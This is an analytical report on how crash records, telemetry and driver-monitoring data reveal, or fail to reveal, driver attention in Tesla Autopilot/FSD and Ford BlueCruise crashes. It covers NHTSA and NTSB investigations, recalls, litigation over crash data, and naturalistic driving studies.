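A sample of crashes makes drivers look less attentive than they usually are, because it leaves out most drivers who brake in time. Suppose drivers are inattentive in one of every 1,000 encounters with a hazard and crash in half of those, while attentive drivers crash in one of every 10,000 encounters. Inattentive drivers would then account for 83% of the crashes. These rates are invented, but they show that NHTSA's figure of 82% for late or absent braking is compatible with drivers who pay attention in 99.9% of encounters with a hazard.

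The sample also has no comparison group of crashes in manual driving, where drivers may brake late too, so it cannot show that Autopilot made drivers less attentive or crashes more likely. To test this, NHTSA would have needed similar records from similar roads with Autopilot off, and the mileage in each mode. Studies of where drivers look on ordinary journeys can help show whether Autopilot affects their attention.

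The finding about the attention check is better supported. NHTSA had a few clear examples of drivers who passed the check and still failed to respond to a visible hazard, which is enough to show that this can happen. It could not say how often this happens per mile or how many crashes the check prevents.

Another weakness is that NHTSA excluded 489 crashes, or 51% of the total. Many of these exclusions are easy to defend, such as those of crashes that another driver caused. But 131 crashes were excluded because they had too little data, and if all of them belonged to the three patterns, the number of crashes in those patterns would rise from 467 to 598. Investigators also had to judge who was at fault and what an attentive driver would have seen, often knowing how the crash had happened. NHTSA's summaries report no repeat labelling of the kind that Wang and Zhou used to test their own judgements.

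Tesla did not know about every crash. Its cars can send crash data only if they have a mobile signal and the antenna survives. Even then, the data Tesla receives is largely from crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the bonnet mechanism that protects pedestrians. NHTSA's review of national data for 2021 found that airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry.

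This gap affects Tesla's published crash rates, which typically give the miles driven per deployment of such a device. These rates may be informative about severe crashes, but they do not cover all crashes. Most other manufacturers relied mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes, so NHTSA did not base its finding on a simple comparison of manufacturers' crash counts.

### The recall and Tesla's position

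Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. But it said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. It had identified nine warranty claims that might be related to the problem.

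In its filing, Tesla emphasises that the driver operates the car at all times and is responsible for watching the road, keeping both hands on the wheel and intervening when necessary. NHTSA had addressed this argument in 2022, when it wrote that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design. On this view, a system that depends on human supervision must be designed to help people provide it.

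The remedy was a software update that Tesla sent to the cars over the air. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- An optional setting makes an accidental steering override cancel the cruise control as well, so that the car slows noticeably.
- The attention requirements become stricter as the car approaches traffic controls away from highways.
- The system monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot comes on.
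- Drivers lose access to Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention alerts are larger and higher on the screen.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, as having received the remedy by January 2026. But owners of cars already on the road had to turn on the new override setting themselves, and could turn it off, even while driving. A car could therefore count as remedied even if its response to an accidental override had not changed.

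### Did the recall work?

NHTSA closed its investigation EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a query into the recall remedy, RQ24009, the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes after the update, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal crashes, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override. With the camera covered, NHTSA's test centre found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) he struggled to believe that much analysis had shown the changes would improve safety.

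The 20 crashes do not show whether the remedy worked. In the later part of EA22002, NHTSA had found 216 crashes of the same three types in about a year, or roughly 17 a month. The recorded rate in the four and a half months after the recall was lower, at fewer than five a month, but the update reached the cars gradually, the count was preliminary, and reports of some crashes may not yet have arrived. NHTSA treated the 20 crashes as a reason for concern.

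To settle the question, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also requested counts of hands-on-wheel warnings, the Autopilot suspensions each car had received, and the number of cars with the new override setting turned on. With these, NHTSA could compare crashes and warnings per mile before and after the recall, but it would still have to allow for other software changes Tesla made around the same time.

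Tesla first responded in July 2024. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), there is no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire response. The query still appears to be open, with no published finding on whether the remedy worked.

### Full Self-Driving and warnings that came too late

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more capable Tesla system that can also obey traffic signals and change lanes, but the driver must still supervise it. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 its list had grown to nine crashes, one of them fatal. That month it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars.

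This investigation is about the car's warnings to the driver. FSD relies on cameras, and separate software should detect when glare, fog or dust keeps them from working properly. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software missed the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. An attentive driver can see fog, but may not know that the system has lost track of the car ahead. NHTSA writes in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that drivers may not have known they needed to intervene. A log that records only which mode is on might not reveal this confusion, because FSD can stay on while its ability to detect hazards deteriorates.

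Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes the list of crashes may be incomplete, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labels that prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged.

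In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode and for the time between the loss of visibility and the alert. It also asked why Tesla had changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and NHTSA has announced no outcome. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD.

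Drivers still seem able to defeat the attention checks. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Like the crashes, the videos cannot show how common the problem is.

Car records can also suggest that the automation was not at fault. After a Tesla ran into a house and killed a woman in 2026, federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. This suggests that the self-driving software did not cause the crash, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

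### Who holds the crash data

NHTSA can demand records from a manufacturer and seek penalties if the manufacturer does not provide them. Injured people and bereaved families may have to sue to get them, and even then they may not know what records exist. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on when it went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

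In this case the telemetry worked. According to Electrek (2025), a trade news site whose account is hostile to Tesla, the car sent video and other crash data to the company within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. But *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. The plaintiffs then enlisted a hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the car and found confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data was on its servers. According to ITC.ua, Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied any deliberate concealment. The recovered data showed that Autopilot had detected pedestrians before the collision.

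In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Two specialists interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) emphasised Tesla's marketing, its weak driver monitoring and its failure to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. They did not attribute the punitive damages to the missing data. One of them, Koopman, cautioned that he had not yet been able to read the trial transcripts.

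The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the company had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, Electrek reports. These arguments concern liability and damages, so the ruling may do little to change who can obtain crash data.

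People outside a lawsuit usually have only the published federal reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes crashes in which those reports listed one of the systems as engaged, but redactions limited what the public could learn about the crashes.

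## Ford BlueCruise: what the records of two fatal crashes left out

The Tesla that crashed in Key Largo sent its crash data to the company within about three minutes. Ford took two weeks to learn of a fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, and a month to learn of another in Philadelphia. In both crashes, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at more than 70 miles an hour with BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, switched on. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways that Ford has approved, as long as they keep watching the road.

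The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, examined both crashes. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes each of the cars' recorders, including those that stored nothing useful.

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford in San Antonio hit a Honda CR-V in the centre lane and killed its driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Ford in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius. The Elantra and Prius drivers both died. In both crashes, the records show no braking or evasive steering by the Ford or its driver.

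The cars' inaction was partly a design choice. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because the software might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual does not mention this. A separate emergency braking system was on in both cars, but it needs high confidence from the camera and radar together. Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night at motorway speed. Avoiding each collision therefore depended on the driver, who may have seen the car slow for moving traffic many times and expected it to slow again.

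### Five recorders

Each Ford had three modules that stored data in the car and took part in two telemetry programmes, which Ford used to evaluate BlueCruise.

| Recorder | What it should keep | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, pedals and steering for 5 seconds before impact | Worked: 74.7 mph at impact | Worked: 72.4 mph at impact |
| Driver monitoring module | Gaze for 5 seconds before impact and 1 second after, with one photograph | Worked: mostly looking at the central screen | Worked: gaze towards the windscreen throughout |
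| BlueCruise module | Sensor detections, warnings and road images from 2 seconds before impact | Nothing from the crash | Worked before impact, but most later data were invalid |
| Telematic One | Mode, speed and alerts, once a second on approved roads | Ten minutes of the trip, ending 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematic Two | Changes in gaze and attention alerts, from a random sample of cars | Last entry 6 seconds before impact | Last entry 23 seconds before impact |

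Ford suggested that the BlueCruise module in San Antonio lost power before it could save its data. But police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so at least part of the electrical system still worked, and investigators never found out why the data wasn't saved. Data from the other modules shows that the car did not request emergency braking, but not whether its sensors detected the Honda, which an engineer would need to know to prevent a repeat.

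In Philadelphia the same module worked, but its two-second recording was too short. At the start of the recording, the system detected a moving vehicle ahead, probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. It then detected nothing until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it registered a stationary vehicle. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the module does not record whether the driver received one.

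The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra. With a clear view, the driver could have seen at least 524 feet down the road, or about five seconds ahead at the Ford's speed, but would have had less time if the Genesis was in the way. The module started recording too late to show when the Genesis changed lanes. The NTSB still judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to start avoiding the Elantra, but only at the posted limit of 45 miles an hour.

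No recorder stored the speed limit that the car detected, or whether its speed-limiting cruise control was on. Investigators had to infer the setting from the car's speed. The feature allows at most 20 miles an hour over the limit, so a car doing 71 in a 45 zone must have had it off, assuming that the camera read the signs correctly. The San Antonio car was about 5 miles an hour over the limit, so the feature could have been on or off.

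Police could read the airbag modules themselves, but investigators needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the data from the other two modules. Ford, in turn, needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

### How Ford found out

On 8 March 2024, Ford employees who monitor an online forum for Mach-E owners found a post by the San Antonio driver. Ford obtained the police report the next day and notified NHTSA. In the Philadelphia case, a state police officer asked the NTSB on 2 April whether it had experience with BlueCruise. NTSB investigators then contacted Ford, which learned of the crash on 4 April.

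Ford's telemetry came close to identifying the Philadelphia crash. Telematic Two recorded hands-free BlueCruise in use 23 seconds before impact. About two seconds after impact, the car's emergency-call feature, 911 Assist, began trying to report a frontal crash with deployed airbags. Ford collects data on these calls through another telemetry programme, which does not record whether BlueCruise was on.

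A crash is reportable to NHTSA if it deploys an airbag and the automation was in use within the previous 30 seconds. Two Ford programmes had each recorded one of these facts, but Ford had designed neither to find reportable crashes. Matching their records could have identified the crash much sooner, provided both reached Ford promptly. Matching would not have worked in San Antonio, where 911 Assist made no call. That feature is off by default and needs a paired phone.

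### A fifth of a second resets the timer

Instead of relying mainly on hands on the wheel, as Autopilot did, BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. The attention check then works as follows:

1. The software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel or the central screen. Only the windscreen counts as attention to the road.
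2. A timer runs while the gaze is anywhere else. After five continuous seconds, the car gives an alert. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the alert is only visual. Otherwise it includes a chime.
3. If the driver ignores a visual alert for three more seconds, the chime sounds.
4. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration or similar physical signal. Finally it brakes, either to about 6 miles an hour or to a complete stop.
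5. A look at the road normally resets the timer to zero, even if it lasts only 0.2 seconds.

Because of the last step in these rules, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. That driver would be looking away 96% of the time and, at 70 miles an hour, would travel about 150 metres between glances.

The San Antonio driver did something less extreme. In the last five seconds, his gaze moved as follows:

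| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. Each glance at the screen lasted less than a third of the time needed for an alert, and less than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for a single glance at an in-car device. The software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, until impact.

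The Honda had probably been in view for about 12 seconds, so the detailed gaze record covers less than half the time he could have seen it. Telematic Two partly fills the gap by showing alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each triggered only after he had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. Adding these periods to the final five seconds, the NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

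Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, rewards stricter systems that warn a driver who has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Such a system might have warned the San Antonio driver, but the records do not show where he was looking for most of the time between the alerts, so he could have looked at the road for long enough to reset the count.

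### What the San Antonio driver remembered

The driver told police at the scene that BlueCruise was on and that he had been following directions to a charging station. He believed a vehicle had been stopped in his lane, but he had not really seen it: "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He spoke to Ford about two weeks later. According to Ford's notes, he said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". He acknowledged that he might have glanced at the screen, but did not recall any alerts.

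Most of his account conflicts with the gaze record, but he was not necessarily lying. He looked at the road three times in the last five seconds, and a driver who keeps looking up may feel attentive. The car's software had also classified him as attentive. He may also have forgotten the alerts after the shock of the crash, or have stopped noticing them. Investigators could not ask him about this because he declined, through his lawyer, to be interviewed by the NTSB.

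His account is still useful because the gaze record shows only that he was looking at the central screen, not what was on it or why he was looking. His explanation that he was checking the navigation fits the short, repeated glances.

In the photograph from two seconds before impact, his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. He may have been looking down, since according to the gaze record he was looking at the screen at that moment. The photograph alone could suggest that he was falling asleep, but investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

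### A phone that counted as the road

In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen for all five seconds before impact and classed her as attentive with high confidence. The only sign of trouble was in the photograph, which shows her left hand around a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

In November 2024, investigators tested whether a phone could explain this. They put a driver of similar height in an identical, stationary car, matched his position to the photograph and watched the software's output as he looked at various points. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the software correctly placed his gaze on the instruments. When he held a phone there, upright or sideways, and looked at it, the software recorded "Front Windshield". Most of the phone was not visible to the camera, and his line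 of sight to it also pointed towards the road.

Although the test used only one person, it shows that the error can happen. It does not prove that the Philadelphia driver was reading her phone. Phone records show no call or text at the time, and investigators could not check the phone itself for other use. She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired. An impaired driver could look straight at a stopped car and respond too late, which would produce the same gaze record. The NTSB concluded that phone use was likely and that impairment, speed and overreliance on the automation also contributed.

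The gaze data were therefore least informative in the case where they seemed to show the most attentive driver. Only a single photograph gave investigators reason to doubt everything else the car had stored about her in those five seconds. A company that kept the software's classification but discarded the image, perhaps for good privacy reasons, would have had a record of an attentive driver.

### Why most reported crashes involve Teslas

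NHTSA's main source of information on such crashes is Standing General Order 2021-01, in force since 2021. As the NTSB describes it, manufacturers must report a crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of the following applies:

- someone died
- someone went to hospital
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
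- a vehicle had to be towed away

At the time of the two Ford crashes, the deadline was one day for crashes in the first three categories and five days for the rest. An amendment in June 2025 made it five days for all of them.

The deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day the manufacturer learns of it, so a crash the manufacturer never learns of goes unreported. Ford could report the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened and still be on time, because it had found the forum post only the day before.

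Tesla filed 2,439 reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total. No other manufacturer filed more than 99. Other manufacturers' cars also have this technology. Among 2023 models from nine of these manufacturers, which together account for 80% of the US passenger fleet, 54% had lane centring and 68% had adaptive cruise control.

Telemetry explains much of the gap. It was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports, and Tesla accounted for 95% of all telemetry reports. These percentages imply that if the database contained only reports from other sources, such as complaints and insurance claims, Tesla's share would be a little over half instead of 85%. The comparison is rough because Tesla would have learned about some of the crashes it found through telemetry in another way. The remaining difference may have several causes, including how much people use each system and how well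 it works. Separating these causes would require mileage data, which is not collected under the order.

Ford filed 35 reports in the same period. Two list telemetry as the source, but one concerned a test of a system still in development, and according to the description in the other, the driver told Ford. So the reports contain no clear case of Ford learning of a customer's crash through telemetry.

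According to CBT News' *NTSB to hold hearing on BlueCruise crashes*, Ford says drivers have used BlueCruise for more than 500 million motorway miles in 17 countries. Dividing this mileage by the 35 reportable crashes would give a nearly meaningless rate of one per 14 million miles, because the crash reports cover only the United States and only crashes that Ford heard about. Ranking manufacturers by such rates would favour those that hear about fewer of their cars' crashes.

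### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require three things of new cars with partial automation:

- Telemetry must notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes.
- The event data recorder, which in these Fords is part of the airbag module, must store whether the automation was available and engaged, whether it refused to engage, what alerts it gave and any faults.
- The driver monitoring system must add up short glances away from the road, distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it and give its alerts early enough to limit the time spent looking away.

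The NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make the same changes to driver monitoring in its new vehicles, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit speeding. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing these systems. In letters of 14 April 2026, it requested replies within 90 days.

The proposed event data recorders would show whether the automation was on, which the police in Philadelphia could not determine on their own. But the proposal's minimum list of data does not include the driver's gaze. In San Antonio, a recorder that stored only the listed items would have shown that BlueCruise was on and gave no alert in the last five seconds before the crash, but it would not have shown the glances that explain why there was no alert.

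In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and the miles driven with automation on. The NTSB closed that recommendation as superseded in 2026, and its new recommendations don't include mileage reporting. If NHTSA adopted all of them, it would have a much better count of crashes but still lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

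NHTSA has been slow to strengthen its recording requirements. In December 2024 it extended the period that event data recorders must cover from 5 to 20 seconds before a crash and raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 times a second. The longer period would cover all 12 seconds in which the Honda was visible, but the rule requires no data on automation. NHTSA had planned to consider requiring such data but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB called the inaction "alarming" and rated NHTSA's response to its new recommendation on recorders unacceptable from the start.

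NHTSA has done more on driver monitoring. It told the NTSB in July 2025 that it had the expertise to develop performance standards, and it presented early research results that November. It is also investigating BlueCruise. NHTSA says it opened an inquiry in April 2024 after learning of the two fatal crashes and later upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. By June 2025, it knew of four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones, and was asking Ford for more information (NHTSA, 2025).

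In a statement quoted in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford promised only to take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That finding is hard to reconcile with the BlueCruise module's failure to save its data in San Antonio, although the failure did not cause the crash. Ford also called alcohol impairment a key factor in the two crashes. This is fair for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the person who had been drinking was the driver of the stationary Honda, and police saw no sign of intoxication in the Ford driver.

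### Recording rules elsewhere

According to the NTSB, the European Union already requires event data recorders to store the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. It does not name partial automation, but the NTSB reads it as covering the cruise control and automatic steering that make up such a system. A 30-second record of alerts would have included all three that the Ford drivers received, at 29, 26 and 8 seconds before impact. The new American rule covers only 20 seconds and does not require recorders to store alerts. Even if it did, the record would have included only the last of the three.

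UN Regulation No 157 requires cars with approved automated lane keeping systems to keep a log whenever the driver uses the system, whether or not there is a crash. The regulation does not apply to BlueCruise because it covers systems that allow the driver to stop watching the road under certain conditions. The log must record the times when the system was switched on or off, signalled the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Its main purpose is to establish whether the car or the person was driving. The required entries do not include where the driver was looking, so a log like this would have confirmed that BlueCruise was on in San Antonio but would not have recorded the driver's glances at the screen.

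## Recording ordinary drives: attention before anything goes wrong

The Ford driver in San Antonio looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. The crash file can't show how unusual that was, because it contains nothing about drivers who looked away just as much and arrived safely. Researchers need recordings of ordinary trips to find out.

In a naturalistic driving study, volunteers drive wherever they normally would, in their own car or a borrowed one, while cameras and the car's data network record them for weeks. No experimenter sits beside them or stages an emergency. One long-running programme, at MIT, had 122 participants and 511,000 miles of driving in the version Wang and Zhou list.

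The cars that MIT lends out carry four cameras, which film the driver's face, the cabin, the instruments and the road 30 times a second. People label the video frame by frame, marking where the driver is looking and how many hands are on the wheel. A 20-second event contains 600 frames, so researchers usually label only the moments around an event, such as a switch from automation to manual driving. Automatic eye trackers could do this faster, but Morando, Victor and Dozza note in *A reference model for driver attention in automation* that technical limitations long hindered their use on ordinary drives.

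### Where drivers look with the automation on

An early MIT study, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analyzed 290 cases of drivers switching Autopilot off on a highway when there was no emergency. According to ScienceAlert, 22% of glances at the central screen lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% with it off.

Drivers can start to look away from the road as soon as they turn on automation. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* describes 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after they switched on Autopilot, the share of glances down or towards the centre of the dashboard rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%.

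A glance pattern does not necessarily mean that a driver is distracted. CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) raised this objection to headlines that presented the study of 290 disengagements as proof that every Tesla driver becomes inattentive. In a Model 3, for example, the central screen is the only display, so a driver has to look at it to check the speed or read a message from Autopilot.

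The choice of moments may also exaggerate the effect of automation. Drivers often switch it off because they are about to change lanes or leave the highway, which requires more attention whoever is steering. ScienceAlert reports that drivers glanced at mirrors and side windows more often during manual driving, as one would expect before a lane change. Drivers may also switch Autopilot on when the road is quiet and looking away seems safe. A fairer test would compare similar stretches of road driven with and without automation.

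### When the system hands back control

*Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer) covers the opposite case, in which the system asks the driver to take over. Between April 2018 and May 2019, 14 drivers each borrowed a Cadillac CT6 for a month. The car's Super Cruise system allows hands-free driving on mapped highways and uses a camera to check which way the driver's head is facing.

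Super Cruise initiated 265 disengagements in 5,514 miles, or about one every 21 miles. The researchers analysed the 187 in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and the system had been on for at least ten seconds. In 89% of these, the cruise control stayed on after the steering assistance ended. Some Autopilot drivers entered this same half-automated state by accident, but Super Cruise had alerted the driver.

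| Measure | Before the disengagement | After |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the road, within 5 seconds | 83% | 68% |
| Glances at the instrument panel, within 5 seconds | 8% | 27% |
| Shifts of gaze between areas, within 10 seconds, all events | 845 | 1,218 |
| Length of a long glance at the road (85th percentile) | 6.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

Drivers looked at the road less just after the system told them to take control, probably because they were trying to find out what the automation was doing. Glances down or at the centre of the dashboard, where drivers keep phones and find entertainment, fell from 5% to 2%. Anyone who measured only the time spent looking away from the road would have classed these drivers as distracted.

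Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver does, so the difference is less alarming than it may seem. *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023) found that the share of drivers with a hand on the wheel settled after 1.5 seconds, but that glances at the road took an average of 6.1 seconds to start recovering. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels nearly 180 metres in that time. Someone looking only at a log of steering input would have concluded that the driver was ready much sooner.

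Warnings can have the same side effect. In the IIHS and MIT study of new Autopilot users, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before an initial attention reminder and 56% of the time during it, because they looked at the screen that displayed the reminder. Designers could reduce this by putting such messages closer to the driver's view of the road.

### Why drivers take over when nothing is wrong

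These MIT recordings are several years old and come from a few car models. Wang and Zhou's 2026 collection covers 99 models, and in about two thirds of its takeovers, drivers took control from the car's factory system.

The routine takeovers that Wang and Zhou set aside were most often for turns (25% of all clips), stops for a light or sign (19%), and lane changes (16%). The systems often can't do these things, so a takeover may show only that the driver knows the system's limits.

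Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as hard braking or a very small gap. In 43% of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. Sharp bends appeared in 16%, a large or very close vehicle in 14% and a sudden cut-in in 11%. Some cases fell into more than one category. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. The car's own system may have missed it too, but the recordings don't include the manufacturer's internal data needed to check.

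Between the routine turns and the dangerous moments are cases in which the driver simply disagrees with how the car is driving. Wang and Zhou tested this with a quantity called looming, which is the speed at which the gap is closing divided by the length of the gap:

looming = closing speed ÷ gap

A car that is 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has a looming value of 0.10 per second. The researchers took three steps:

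1. They used 822 takeovers to model how strongly drivers brake at a given speed, gap and looming value.
2. They went back to the assisted driving before a takeover and simulated one second of it as if this typical driver had been in control.
3. They subtracted the simulated looming from the real value. Any positive remainder is excess looming, which means that the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than the typical driver would have allowed.

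The data included 1,887 episodes of closing on a vehicle, 308 of which ended in a disengagement within three seconds. Each extra 0.01 of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second. In the example above, 0.01 is the difference between closing at 5 metres a second and closing at 5.5. Drivers seem to notice small differences between how the car brakes and how they would brake.

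This suggests that a manufacturer could use takeover data to find situations in which its cars brake later than customers like, even if the cars would have stopped in time. Crash reports could not support that use. But the finding doesn't prove that late braking caused the takeovers, and adding excess looming to predictions that already used speed and looming only raised their score from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

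### Predicting a change of control

If software could predict takeovers reliably, it might also help to detect inattention. A driver who does nothing when most drivers would take over may not have noticed the problem.

The BATON collection is useful here because it includes 1,800 handovers, in which the driver switches the assistance on, as well as takeovers. Its models depended heavily on the driver's inputs. When Wang and colleagues allowed one false alarm per hour of driving, the best model caught 28% of takeovers with those inputs and at most 2% without them.

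Handovers were also hard to predict, and the models caught 7% of them at the same false-alarm rate. Scores nearly doubled when the models had data from earlier trips by the same driver, which suggests that switching the automation on is partly a personal habit. Adding video raised the best score for drivers new to the models by 42%, presumably because people prefer to use the assistance on certain kinds of road.

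MIT researchers are more optimistic. In *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*, Wu (2026) describes a paper by Bridge Zhao and Pnina Gershon that found detectable changes in the driver's behaviour, the car's motion and the surroundings several seconds before control passed between the driver and the automation. Wu concludes that driver-assistance systems could use these changes to anticipate a transfer.

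Both results could be right. Drivers may often shift position or look in the mirror before taking over, but also do so many times without taking over, which would make a real change in behaviour a poor alarm. Wu gives no false-alarm rate. Whether behaviour predicts a takeover also depends on what counts as a prediction. A foot moving to the brake comes before the disengagement, but by then the driver has already decided. BATON's stricter test excluded pedal and steering data, and its input ended at least a second before the driver used either control. Wang and colleagues suggest that better measurements of the driver, such as gaze or physiological signals, are the most plausible way to improve on their result.

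### A month with the same car

How drivers behave on their first day with automation may not predict how they behave in the fourth week. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent a Volvo S90 to 29 Boston-area drivers for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers measured how often drivers were handling something, such as a phone, the car's controls, food or a hairbrush.

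During the study, Volvo dealers updated the software twice without the researchers asking, so Reagan and colleagues split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of highway driving time the drivers spent handling something.

| Software | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, first and second halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
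| Original | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| After the first update | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| After both updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

In the last two weeks of the study, all three groups did these things more often with Pilot Assist than without it, and IIHS summarised the whole study this way. But in the first two weeks, the drivers with the original software and those with only the first update did them less often with Pilot Assist on. They seem to have been cautious at first and relaxed once they trusted it. Researchers could have concluded from a one-week study that Pilot Assist made drivers more careful.

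The evidence for this change is thinner than it appears from the percentages. The figure of 24.7% after the first update comes from about 36 minutes of driving by a group of ten people. In the last two weeks, this was the only group with a statistically significant overall difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving.

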